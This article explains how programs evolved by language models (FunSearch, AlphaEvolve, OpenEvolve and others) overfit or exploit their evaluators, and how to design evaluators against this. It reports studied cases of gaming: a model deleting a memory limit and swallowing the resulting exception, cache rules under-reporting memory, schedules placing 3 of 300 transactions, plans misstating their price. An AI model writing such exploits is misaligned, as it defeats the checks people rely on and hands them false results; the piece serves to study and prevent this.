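# Overfitting and evaluator exploitation when language models evolve programs

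## How a language model evolves a program against a score

In evolutionary program search, a computer writes many versions of a program, runs and scores each one, and makes new versions from those that scored well. The older form, genetic programming, changed code by fixed mutation rules that a person had to design for each problem. In the newer form, a large language model reads a few earlier programs and writes another. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are the best-known of these newer systems. Researchers have used them to find mathematical constructions, rules for packing and scheduling, and faster code for the chips that train language models.

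An evolved program is the product of repeated changes written by a language model and selection by score. It has the highest score among thousands or millions of candidates. Whether it also does its intended job well depends on what the score measured and on which inputs, and it can fail in more than one way.

### One round of the loop

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2023) introduced FunSearch. The user supplies code that scores candidates, and a starting program that can be as simple as a function returning a constant. Usually the user also fixes most of the program as a skeleton and leaves one short function open to change. The cap set problem, for example, asks for the largest collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three vectors sum to zero modulo 3. The skeleton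 starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector it can without creating such a triple, and the open function assigns the priorities.

FunSearch keeps its programs in several separate populations, called islands, so that one early success does not crowd out everything else. It begins each round by picking an island at random and drawing two parent programs from it, with odds that favour high scores and, among programs that score identically on every input, short ones. It puts both parents in a prompt, labelling the weaker one v0 and the stronger v1, and adds the header of a new function, v2. The language model writes the body of v2.

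The evaluator, the code that scores candidate programs, then runs the new function on a list of inputs. For cap sets, these are the dimensions of interest; for a packing rule, they are packing problems. The evaluator discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns an invalid answer. It combines each remaining program's scores on the separate inputs into one number, such as their mean, and the program joins the island its parents came from.

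FunSearch stores every valid program, including bad ones, and selects among them by score afterwards. A low-scoring program rarely becomes a parent. Every four hours, FunSearch also clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each of them from the best program on a surviving island.

A single round achieves little. The results in the *Nature* paper took on the order of a million model-written programs per problem, and only 4 of 140 complete runs found the record cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions. The winner is therefore the highest scorer among a very large number of programs. Selecting this way is harmless if the score measures exactly what the user wants, but less so if the score is only a proxy.

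*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) keeps FunSearch's loop but lets the model edit whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any language. The evaluator may run for hours and return several metrics, and the search needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. The prompt also includes more feedback, meaning whatever the search returns to the language model after scoring a candidate. Asankhaya Sharma's OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of a similar loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems.

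### Where the score and the program's worth come apart

Search instances are the inputs on which the evaluator scores candidates during the search, and the resulting number is the search score. Held-out instances are inputs used only to test what the search produced. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used both for bin packing, evolving a rule on generated problems and then testing it on a public benchmark.

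The user cares about the search score only as a sign of something else, namely how well the program does its real job on the inputs it will meet. The difference between the two splits into three parts. The split is bookkeeping introduced here, not a result from the literature. Write E for the average score that the evaluator gives, and V for the average true worth in the same unit. Let S stand for the search instances, D for the distribution they came from, and U for the inputs met in use. Then

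E(S) − V(U) = (E(S) − V(S)) + (V(S) − V(D)) + (V(D) − V(U))

The inner terms cancel, so the equation always holds. E(S) − V(S) is evaluator error, the amount by which the evaluator overstated the program's true performance on the search instances. This error includes evaluator exploitation, a form of reward hacking in which a program gains score through a fault or gap in the evaluator instead of doing the task. V(S) − V(D) is overfitting, the drop in true performance from the search instances to fresh ones of the same kind. V(D) − V(U) is distribution shift, the drop that occurs when the inputs become different in kind.

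The following example illustrates the sum with invented numbers. A search evolves a rule for ordering jobs on a cluster of machines, and the score is the percentage of jobs that finish by their deadline. The search instances are 20 days from last year's log. The evaluator wrongly counts a job that crashed early as finished. The baseline, which is the existing human-designed program that the new one should beat, never crashes a job.

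| Invented figures, % of jobs on time | Evolved rule | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 search days, as the evaluator counts | 90 | 75 |
| The same 20 days, counted correctly | 84 | 75 |
| The other 345 days of that year, counted correctly | 79 | 75 |
| The following year, with a different mix of jobs | 70 | 72 |

Of the 20-point drop from 90 to 70, evaluator error accounts for 6 points, overfitting for 5 and shift for 9. The evolved rule's 15-point lead over the baseline became a 2-point deficit. If the year had stayed the same, the evolved rule would still have led by 4 points.

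Testing on held-out instances would not have caught both problems. If the user had run the rule on the other 345 days with the same faulty evaluator, and crashes were just as common on those days, the score would have been 85. The drop from 90 would have revealed the overfitting, but not the 6 points of evaluator error, which both scores include.

Evaluator error and overfitting both raise the search score, so selection favours programs in which these two gaps happen to be large. Shift does not affect the search score. It can in principle raise or lower performance, though a rule tuned closely to one kind of input will probably do worse on a new kind. In practice, overfitting and shift can be hard to tell apart, because people often assemble search instances by hand, from a benchmark or a convenient log, which leaves it unclear which distribution D is supposed to be.

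### One target, or a rule for future inputs

Novikov and colleagues distinguish problems where a new algorithm is the goal from problems where the algorithm is only a means of constructing or finding something else. Most of the bookkeeping is unnecessary in the second case.

A program that finds a cap set doesn't need to work on future inputs. Once it has printed 512 vectors, the user can delete it and keep the vectors, so it is good for the search to fit the eight-dimensional case as closely as possible. The vectors are easy to check: for each of the 130,816 pairs, exactly one vector would bring the sum to zero, and it must not be in the set. Circle packing, which asks for a given number of non-overlapping circles inside a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii, also has no future inputs. In both problems, the score can mislead only if the evaluator is wrong, for instance if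 it lets circles overlap slightly.

That risk exists even in pure mathematics, because a computer often has to approximate the property it is checking. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One was to find polynomials whose size varies as little as possible around a circle. Their evaluator measured the size at a finite set of points, so it could miss a dip or a peak between them. For speed, they used a fairly coarse set during the search, then checked the resulting constructions on a finer one.

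Programming contests offer both kinds of target. Hash Code was Google's team contest, in which every team received the same input files and submitted outputs for those files only. In *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) wrote a simple greedy solver for each of the eight online qualifying rounds from 2015 to 2022 and used FunSearch to evolve the function that ranks the solver's next steps. They treated each input file as a separate problem. The evolved solutions reached the top percentile of teams in all eight rounds and outscored the winning team in five.

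The evolved code can be closely fitted to a single input. The 2015 round had one input file, and the task was to arrange servers in a data centre to keep the most capacity if any one row failed. The hand-written function scored 348 points, the best one after two hours of evolution scored 405, and a later one scored 413, enough for first place. This last function gives a flat penalty to any server that takes up more than 125 slots, and it is full of constants like 7,357 and 0.475 that have no evident meaning outside that file. For one input of the 2018 round, on scheduling self-driving cars, the score rose from about 3.5 million to 12.3 million. The winning function for that input has a special term that applies only once the clock passes 39,480. That term would be a concern if the function were used to dispatch real cars, but it is legitimate in the contest, where entries only had to handle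 the given files.

The scoring code, which Veličković and colleagues had to write themselves, could still have been wrong. They describe the evaluator and solver for the 2016 round as a significant undertaking, and their implementation was 415 lines long.

Veličković and colleagues then tried a target with private test inputs, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039, held in November 2024. The organisers published only the procedure that generated the inputs. Contestants had to submit a program that draws a polygon around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible on an unseen map. Veličković and colleagues generated 150 maps with the published procedure and evolved a ranking function on them. Its search score was 541,173. On 1,500 fresh maps, the average result implied a total of 528,285 for a random set of 150, with a 95% interval of ±10,397.

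The search score is above the top of that interval, which is consistent with their suspicion that some of the changes had merely fitted the 150 maps. The drop is only about 2.4%, but this probably understates the overfitting, because on the fresh maps they ran the function at four grid sizes and kept the best polygon each time, whereas the search score came from one grid size. They estimated that the program would still have finished between 9th and 17th, so measurable overfitting did not make it a bad program. Distribution shift is hardly a factor, since the organisers drew the hidden maps by the same procedure.

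Georgiev and colleagues made the same distinction when they ran AlphaEvolve. In their search mode, the evolved program is itself a search procedure. It receives the best construction found so far and a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds in that time. One slow call to the language model thus starts a search through perhaps millions of candidates with little compute. This often produces a series of specialised procedures, each suited to the stage the search had reached when it appeared, and none of them has to work anywhere else. On the Tammes problem, where the goal is to place a given number of points on a sphere so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible, the evolved programs often handled certain small numbers of points case by case and used general optimisation after that, which does no harm in search mode.

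In generalizer mode, the language model tries to write a program that solves the problem for every size n, and the program is scored over a range of sizes. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode for the Kakeya problem over finite fields, which is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. They scored each construction by its average result on many large field sizes. A good average does not guarantee good results on untested sizes, and in most applications the only remedy would be more testing, but in mathematics a proof is sometimes possible. For constructions in three dimensions, the reasoning system Deep Think derived exact formulas for the size of the set, and in one instance the theorem-proving system AlphaProof turned the argument into a proof that a computer could check line by line. In four and five dimensions, the mathematicians had to verify Deep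 Think's proofs by hand. Such a proof rules out both overfitting and distribution shift, but only for the cases it covers, which here were the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4.

AlphaEvolve's attempt at Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had no such proof behind it. The problem asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and column. The prompt asked for a construction that works for all n, but the evaluator scored programs only on perfect squares such as 36 or 2025. AlphaEvolve found programs that reached the optimum on the perfect squares, so there was no sign of evaluator error or overfitting. On other values of n, one such program was optimal for some and worse for others. The loss came entirely from the shift to values of n that the evaluator did not score, and the prompt's instruction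 to generalize did not prevent it.

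## Programs that earn the score without doing the task

Evolved programs earned scores without doing the task long before language models wrote them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and colleagues, collects researchers' anecdotes of this happening. One concerns GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code. Its testers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, and scored each candidate repair by checking whether the numbers it returned were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains no numbers out of order.

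This is evaluator exploitation, and it requires no intention to deceive. The search keeps whatever scores well, so it preserves and copies a lucky mistake just as it would a good idea.

### Exploits, overfitting and valid surprises

Held-out instances reveal overfitting because an overfitted program does worse on them, but they usually don't reveal an exploit, which raises the search score and the held-out score by about the same amount. The program that returned an empty list would have passed on a million new lists too, since the testers would have checked them all in the same faulty way. To find the exploit, someone has to measure the result differently, for example by checking that the output contains as many numbers as the input.

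People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a valid program because it looks too good. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three open-source search systems on ten problems from computer systems research. One problem was expert placement. A mixture-of-experts language model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token of text to only a few of them. Operators spread the experts over many GPUs and make extra copies of the busiest ones so that no GPU becomes a bottleneck. A published program that sorts the experts by load and puts each one on the least loaded GPU takes 693 milliseconds. A private version from a frontier laboratory takes 19.5 milliseconds, and the program that the search system ShinkaEvolve found takes 1.51 milliseconds.

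The speed-up didn't come from skipped work, though one of that size easily could have. The evolved program still placed every expert and kept the load about as even as before. It sorts the experts by load and assigns them one at a time from the first GPU to the last, then from the last back to the first. With four GPUs and eight experts of loads 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, each GPU gets a total of 9. This method doesn't need to search for the least loaded GPU, so the program can place all the experts in one batch operation.

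### Requirements missing from the score

The search also found an exploit in the expert placement task. The evaluator scored programs equally on speed and on a balance factor, which is the average number of tokens per GPU divided by the number on the busiest GPU. The search reached a high balance factor by assigning zero weight to 97% of the experts. Presumably those experts added nothing to any GPU's load, so only the other 3% had to be balanced. A real model can't run like this, because some tokens need the experts that the program ignored.

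Cheng and colleagues argue in the same paper that systems research suits automated search because correctness is easy to verify, for example by checking that a load balancer schedules all of its tasks. Such a check is easy, as is the rule they later added that every expert must have at least one replica. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and a requirement that every engineer takes for granted is easy to leave out. A more explicit prompt might have made the exploit rarer, but the flaw was in the evaluator, which would still have accepted it.

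On a task called Prism, which places models on GPUs, the code did contain the requirement, as a variable holding the GPU's memory limit. Cheng and colleagues had let OpenEvolve rewrite the whole file, and the language model deleted the variable. The missing variable then caused an exception, an error that normally stops a program. The evolved program caught the exception and kept running, so nothing enforced the limit.

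It is harder to blame only the evaluator in this case, because the limit was visible to the model, which removed it. But catching exceptions is an ordinary defensive habit in programming, and a search that tries many edits will eventually combine a careless deletion with an exception handler that hides the consequences. Either way, the evaluator was vulnerable because it relied on a limit that candidates could change. Exploits were rarer and less subtle when Cheng and colleagues restricted the model to small edits within a marked block of code.

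### Figures the evaluator takes on trust

Some evaluators compute the score partly from numbers that the candidate program supplies. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, EuroSys 2027) describes a case involving caches. A cache keeps copies of data in fast storage, and when it is full, an eviction rule determines which object to drop. The simplest rule, first in, first out (FIFO), drops the oldest one. More elaborate rules keep notes on each object, such as a count of its uses, and these notes take up space. The simulator, libCacheSim, accounts for that space but relies on each rule to report how many bytes its notes need.

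Dwivedula and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write and refine cache eviction rules for fifty rounds, scoring them on ten recorded workloads. Several rules, including the best one, reported using 16 bytes per object but used up to 40. The simulator therefore let more objects into the cache than would have fitted, which raised the share of requests the cache could answer. The effect is larger for small objects. Hiding 24 bytes per object makes room for about 0.6% more objects if each is a 4,096-byte block of disk data, and about 21% more if each is 100 bytes.

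The paper's appendix reports gains over FIFO of 3% to 5.1%, attributes part of them to the under-reporting, and says that all fifty rules had the error. The main text mentions the error in only several rules, and says that after a manual repair the best one beat FIFO by 1.2% to 13.66%. Neither shows how much of the gain came from the under-reporting. I would guess that it was a small part, because the workloads are recordings of disk traffic, where objects tend to be large.

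If all fifty rules did share the error, it gave them an advantage over the FIFO baseline, which reported its memory needs correctly, but little advantage over one another. An error of this kind can make the whole search look more successful than it was while barely changing the ranking of the candidates. The model is partly to blame, because the simulator requires an accurate report and the prompt described the simulator's interfaces. But the evaluator never measured how much memory a rule actually used.

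Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found a similar fault in Cloudcast, one of the tasks that Cheng and colleagues had also used. A Cloudcast program plans how to copy data from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible, and returns the plan as a network of links. The simulator calculated the bill from the link data in the submitted plan instead of the prices in the network it had supplied. A plan could therefore deliver all the data and be billed a fraction of the true cost. Rerunning the program gives the same false bill, so Oved and colleagues could catch the error only by comparing the submitted network with the original.

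### Skipped work, and an audit of 600 searches

Programs can also cut cost or time by doing less of the job. When Cheng and colleagues let the search rewrite the whole Cloudcast program instead of only its route-finding function, the resulting program left out some of the data and cut the measured cost by 90%. In another of their tasks, tuning a group of cooperating language-model agents, some candidates scored highly by bypassing one stage of the evaluation.

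Oved and colleagues measured how often this happens and how much it distorts the results. They mainly wanted to know whether evolution beats asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best one. They took the logs of 600 searches, covering five tasks and three systems: OpenEvolve and the newer EvoX and AdaEvolve. Each combination of task and system had 40 runs of 200 candidates, with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini writing the code. They also drew 8,000 independent programs per task and scored them with the same evaluators.

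In the transaction scheduling task, a program chooses the order in which a database runs 300 transactions. AdaEvolve's best program placed only 3 of them, but the evaluator accepted the schedule and scored it about five times as high as the best independent sample.

The reason is probably a shortcut in the scoring. The aim is high throughput, meaning many transactions per unit of time, which Cheng and colleagues note is equivalent to finishing the whole schedule as early as possible. That is true as long as every schedule contains the same transactions, but a program that can leave some out can finish early without getting more work done.

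Oved and colleagues audited winning programs by running them again and checking directly how much of the task each had completed. They went through each search's candidates in order and re-ran one only if its score would have beaten the best valid score so far, which took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. The table shows the results. A lead is the best evolved score divided by the best score from independent sampling with the same number of tokens, so 1 means that evolution had no advantage.

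| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | AdaEvolve's lead fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 | Under 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | A plan that misstates its own price | 2 of 113 | EvoX's lead fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
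| Prism | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | None, as a check had already excluded them |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn triangles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |

Three of the five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the work. The two mathematical evaluators, which validate the output themselves, did not. The Heilbronn evaluator, for instance, rejects an answer unless every point is inside the required triangle.

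The audit also changed which system looked best. On transaction scheduling, OpenEvolve's lead fell from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX kept its 1.04 because all 40 of its winning programs placed every transaction. AdaEvolve went from a large lead to a tie for last. Only 3 of 120 runs ended in the exploit, but those runs had by far the highest scores, and researchers normally report the best of many runs.

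Selection spreads an exploit within a run as well. A program with a very high score is likely to be chosen as a parent, so the language model keeps receiving it as the example to improve on. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. Oved and colleagues had to drop three runs from the corrected comparison because all the top-ranked programs in those runs used the exploit.

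After the audit, and with tokens counted equally, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the lead was 23% to 28%. The comparison somewhat understates evolution's lead, because its scores were still rising when the independent samples ran out. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of gpt-5-mini, the average lead on the three systems tasks was larger, at 30%.

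### Approximate checks in mathematics

In other AlphaEvolve experiments, the search exploited gaps like the one in the polynomial problem's approximate check. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator tested a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at separate points.

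An evaluator that tests a function only at multiples of 0.1 can wrongly accept it as positive everywhere. For example, (x − 0.03)(x − 0.07) is positive at every multiple of 0.1 but negative between 0.03 and 0.07. A finer set of points would catch this function, but other functions would still dip below zero between the new points.

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried went wrong in a related way. The overlap between a function f and a copy of itself shifted by a distance t is the integral of f(x)f(x + t) over all x. The task is to make the smallest overlap for any t between 0 and 1 as large as possible, relative to the square of the integral of |f|. Earlier work had shown that the best possible value lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function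 that exploited the integration method to get an impossibly high score.

Numerical integration estimates the area under a curve from its height at selected points. A function that is 1 at exactly those points and 0 everywhere else has no area under it, but the estimate would be the same as for a function that is 1 everywhere. A search that may choose any function can choose one like this. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of fixed width, whose integrals a computer can add up directly. The task statement was also partly at fault, because it allowed functions that the evaluator could not integrate correctly.

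This exploit was easy to notice because a proof rules out any value above 0.411. On a problem with no known upper limit, a smaller false score could have been mistaken for a discovery.

Rounding creates another gap between the score and the task. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. The evaluator adds a penalty of 2 − d for each pair of unit spheres whose centres are a distance d less than 2 apart. A valid arrangement has a total penalty of zero, but rounding often makes the calculated total slightly positive, so the evaluator has to tolerate a small overlap. Georgiev and colleagues accepted totals below roughly 10⁻²⁰, which is small enough for them to prove that an exact arrangement exists.

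Without such a proof, a program can raise its score by exploiting the tolerance. Suppose a circle-packing evaluator ignores overlaps of up to one millionth. A program can then enlarge every circle's radius by half a millionth, and with 26 circles the sum of the radii rises by 0.000013. That error is negligible in most engineering, but it would matter for a record decided at the fifth decimal place.

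Accurate checks may be too slow for a search with thousands of candidates. Georgiev and colleagues compared two evaluators on a problem that depends on the last point at which a function changes sign. The fast one, which they call leaky, used ordinary floating-point numbers, and the slower one used exact fractions. An evaluator that misses the last sign change will report a better result than the function actually achieves.

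Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, encountered both an exploit and a misleading perfect score. Shapes defined by polynomial equations can have singular points, such as where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians remove these points with blow-ups, which replace a point with the set of all directions through it. One way to prove that repeated blow-ups eventually remove all the singular points is to find a ranking function, a value computed from the singularity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. Such functions exist for the ordinary number systems, but nobody knows a suitable one in four or more dimensions for number systems where adding 1 to itself p times gives 0, for some prime p.

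Bérczi's evaluator simulated blow-ups on a list of test singularities and counted how often a candidate ranking function failed to fall as required. In the first few runs, the evaluator accidentally gave candidates information that depended on time, such as the number of extra pieces that blow-ups had added to the shape so far, which grows as the process continues. A function such as 1,000 minus that number would fall throughout a short simulation on any singularity, but this would be no evidence that the process ends. Because the function would score just as well on new singularities, it is an exploit rather than a case of overfitting.

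The misleading perfect score came instead from fitting a finite list of test cases. Bérczi evolved a function with no violations on 71 test singularities, then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on the function. He extended the list to 100 deliberately difficult cases, including the counterexamples, and evolved a new function with no violations on any of them. Passing the listed cases and failing on others is closer to overfitting or distribution shift than to an exploit. The boundary is blurred in mathematics, though, because the intended claim covers every singularity of the given type and any finite list leaves some out.

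### Judges that give different scores to the same program

Georgiev and colleagues also name unreliable queries to cheap language models among the loopholes. A language model normally writes its answers by random sampling, so a model acting as judge can give the same program different scores, and a program may win because it happened to get a high one. Unlike with the exploits above, scoring the program again would probably remove the advantage. However, if a program's output contains something that reliably raises the judge's score, neither scoring it again nor using fresh inputs removes the advantage.

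Cheng and colleagues saw the effects of random scores on tasks where the randomness came from a simulator rather than a language model. One task was to control congestion in a data-centre network, where the simulated data flows started at random times within a 10-millisecond window. ShinkaEvolve periodically summarises what has worked so far to guide later candidates, and it tended to treat lucky early results as useful patterns. GEPA first tries each candidate on a small sample and continues only if the score improves. It rejected 89% to 97% of candidates on this task, including valid ones that had been unlucky. Of the three systems, OpenEvolve coped best, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to its diverse population averaging out some of the noise. Random scoring is a fault of the evaluator that can make a search discard good programs as well as keep bad ones.

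### Does an exploit show only an incomplete specification?

One view of all these cases is that the user asked for the wrong thing and the program did exactly that. Bérczi comes close to this view in advising other mathematicians that correctness is "inseparable from the specification of the scoring function". The audit by Oved and colleagues gives it some support, because the two evaluators that validated the output had no invalid winners in 240 runs, even though the search systems and language model were the same as on the other tasks.

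Whether a program counts as a solution can also depend on how the task is stated. In the usual form of transaction scheduling, the scheduler must work quickly and does not know in advance which data each transaction will read or write. Some of OpenEvolve's early candidates for this version exceeded the running-time limit. Cheng and colleagues also posed an offline version, where the whole batch of transactions is known beforehand. OpenEvolve's winning program for that version compares the cost of running each pair of transactions in either order and tries many complete schedules before choosing one. This is a legitimate solution to the offline version, but it would break the rules of the usual one.

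The objection to this view is that the specifications were often more complete than it implies. The memory limit in Prism was written in the code, and the cache simulator's documented interface included the rule about reporting memory. Unlike GenProg's mutation rules, a language model can read instructions. A human programmer given the expert placement task would know without being told that the other 97% of the experts need a place. People use language models for such work partly because the models can fill in unwritten requirements like this one, so it is reasonable to count it as a model failure when they don't.

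There is little evidence on how much the choice of model matters. When Oved and colleagues repeated the systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning transaction schedules were complete, while 3 of the 120 from gpt-5-mini were incomplete. That difference could easily be luck, because if the two models were equally prone to the exploit, all three cases would come from the same model about a quarter of the time. On Cloudcast, three of the Gemini winners misstated their price.

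Dwivedula and colleagues repeated their cache experiment with the same model running in Claude Code, an agent that can read through a codebase and run tools. None of the ten rules it produced under-reported their memory, but several, including the best, overwrote a field that the simulator specifies as read-only. The second-best rule also had a bug that could free the same piece of memory twice, which the evaluator missed because it never called the affected function. The bug was serious, but it was not an exploit because the rule's score did not depend on it. More access to the code seems to have prevented the under-reporting but not these other errors.

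A more careful model would write exploits less often, but a search samples many candidates. If a model wrote an exploit in one of every 10,000 candidates on average, a search of 8,000 candidates would still have about a 55% chance of containing at least one. If that exploit scores as far above the rest as the schedule with three transactions did, the search will select it.

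## Evaluator design: what to check, what to hide and what to lock

Most of the exploits above worked because the evaluator accepted something that the candidate program had supplied or could change. The fixes often need only a few extra lines of code, but each one adds running time, limits how the model can improve the program, or hides information that would have helped the search.

### Recompute what the program reports

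An evaluator should take only the answer from the program, such as a schedule or a packing, and calculate everything else itself. For Cloudcast, it should look up each link's price in its own copy of the network and follow the plan to check that all the data arrive. For transaction scheduling, it should check that the schedule contains each of the 300 transactions exactly once, because a program could pass a simple count by listing one quick transaction 300 times. The program should also work on a copy of the input so that it can't alter data the evaluator needs afterwards.

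An evaluator can easily compute a quantity that follows from the program's answer. The memory that a cache rule uses can't be computed this way, so the evaluator has to measure it while the rule runs, for example by counting the bytes the rule requests. Such an evaluator takes more work to build and slows the simulation.

A correctly calculated score is still misleading if it leaves out a requirement, as happened when a program ignored most of the experts it had to place. The rule Cheng and colleagues added later fixes only that case. Simulating the traffic after placement would be slower, but it would have caught the fault without a special rule, because tokens for the missing experts would have had no destination.

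### Reject invalid results

Many evaluators subtract a penalty when a program breaks a constraint, so a program can raise its score by breaking the constraint whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Suppose a van can carry 100 parcels, each parcel loaded earns 5 points, and the evaluator subtracts 3 points for each parcel over the limit. A full van scores 500, but a van with 120 parcels scores 600 − 60 = 540. Raising the penalty to 6 points lowers the overloaded van's score to 480, but if some parcels are worth 8 points, each extra one of those still adds 2 points.

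Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, an undated page of advice for AlphaEvolve users, recommends raising the penalty substantially when programs ignore a constraint. If that fails, it suggests telling the model that violations are invalid regardless of score. A higher penalty works only if it exceeds the largest gain any violation could bring, and a search over thousands of candidates is likely to find a case the user overlooked. If the evaluator rejects invalid results outright, the user doesn't have to estimate that gain.

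If a program gives an invalid answer on any instance, the evaluator has to reject the whole program. Suppose it instead scores each invalid answer as zero and averages over 20 instances. A valid program that scores 100 on every instance averages 100. A program that gives one invalid answer and scores 110 on the other 19 instances averages 104.5, so it would rank higher.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of −10,000 or −100,000 for programs that fail basic checks. If this number replaces the program's score, the program is effectively rejected. If the evaluator instead deducts that many points, the effect depends on the scale of the scores. The winning function for the self-driving cars scored about 12.3 million, so deducting 100,000 points would lower its score by less than 1%.

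Rejecting invalid solutions gives the search no direction. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders in which every pair touches, a score that varied smoothly with the distances worked better and faster than counting the touching cylinders and giving illegal arrangements a score of minus infinity. Google Cloud likewise advises giving 0.8 to a program that passes four of five tests, and treating even hard limits as soft ones, so that AlphaEvolve can build on programs that are nearly right.

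An evaluator can offer this guidance and still rank every invalid program below every valid one, so that a high value can't make up for a violation. In the van example, a valid load would keep its value, which is never below zero, and an invalid load would score −1 minus the number of parcels over the limit. A load of 120 parcels then scores −21 and a load of 101 scores −2, so the search can still move towards validity. An empty van, with a score of 0, would outrank both, so the search may lose some promising ideas, but the van with 120 parcels could never win.

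### Close the gaps between sample points

An evaluator that samples a function at separate points can rule out a dip below zero between them if it has a bound on how fast the function can change. The earlier example, f(x) = (x − 0.03)(x − 0.07), equals 0.0021 at both ends of the interval from 0 to 0.1. On this interval its slope is never steeper than 0.1, and no point is more than 0.05 from an end, so f can fall at most 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 below 0.0021. This gives a lower bound of −0.0029, so the evaluator cannot certify that f is positive and rejects it. The rejection is correct, since f(0.05) = −0.0004. If the function were 0.01 higher everywhere, the bound would be 0.0071, and the same two samples would prove it positive on the whole interval.

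Interval arithmetic automates this kind of reasoning. Each calculation returns a lower bound, rounded down, and an upper bound, rounded up. The true value always lies between them, so rounding cannot produce a false pass. The bounds are often too wide, though. If f were 0.001 higher, it would be positive everywhere, but its lower bound from the two end points would be −0.0019. To accept the function, the evaluator would have to split the interval into many smaller pieces, which takes time.

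A practical compromise is to run a fast check on every candidate and a rigorous one, with interval bounds or exact fractions, on any candidate that would become the new best. There should be few of these, since Oved and colleagues had to re-run only about six per search in their audit. The rigorous check should come before the candidate can become a parent, because if it comes only at the end, the search may have spent most of its budget refining an exploit.

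An evaluator that can't avoid a tolerance can score a corrected answer instead of the submitted one. For example, a circle-packing evaluator that ignores overlaps of up to one millionth can shrink every radius by half a millionth before scoring. The circles then no longer overlap, and a program gains nothing by enlarging them to use up the tolerance.

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee but is rarely available. Georgiev and colleagues first tested Deep Think's formulas for their three-dimensional Kakeya sets against sizes they had computed for several primes. One formula is p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8. For p = 5 it gives 53 of the 125 points, which a program can confirm by counting. Such a match made the accompanying proof more credible but did not show that it was correct. AlphaProof could produce a computer-checked proof only when the argument was simple enough and used only mathematics already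 in the proof checker's library. In four dimensions Deep Think found no exact formula, so they could not check against computed sizes either.

### Limit what the model may edit

The safest design makes it impossible for a candidate to produce an invalid answer. With FunSearch's cap set skeleton, for example, the worst a poor priority function can do is produce a small cap set. Where that isn't possible, limits and scoring code should at least be outside the file that the model edits, unlike the memory limit in Prism.

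A narrow interface can also help the search. When Cheng and colleagues exposed the simulator's internals in the Cloudcast prompt, the model wasted iterations on details unrelated to the algorithm. They recommend showing only the function to improve and a few helper functions.

But locking code can also prevent improvements. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, used their search system EvoTrias to improve the local search in OR-Tools, Google's open-source optimisation software. OR-Tools has about 680,000 lines of code, and the quality of its answers depends on several functions that have to change together. Candidates could edit four files totalling 5,073 lines. The evaluator applied each change to a fresh copy of the software and compared the results with stored ones from the original version. The best candidate scored 13.2% higher than the original on the 300 problems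 that guided the search.

This lock protected the scoring code and the problems. However, the scoring script read each result from the solver's log, and the four editable files included the code that measures constraint violations. Independently checking every solution against the original problem would remove the need to trust the log.

### Fix the random seeds, but hide them

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If the evaluator generates its inputs from a fixed seed, it tests every candidate on the same inputs. No program can then score higher by getting easier inputs, and anyone can reproduce the scores.

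Fixing the evaluator's random seed does not remove luck. In the congestion task, where data flows start at random times, a rule that happens to suit one set of start times would score well every time the evaluator ran it. Averaging over more seeds reduces this effect, but ten seeds take ten times as long as one. Changing the seed between rounds also helps, but the evaluator then has to score the surviving programs again, because their old scores come from different inputs.

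If the model can read the random seed used to generate the test data, it could write a program that reproduces the data instead of solving the task. For example, if the task is to remove random noise from a signal, a program that contains the generator and the seed could recreate the noise and subtract it exactly, but that program would be useless on a real signal. The seed should therefore be secret, and the final test should use a different one.

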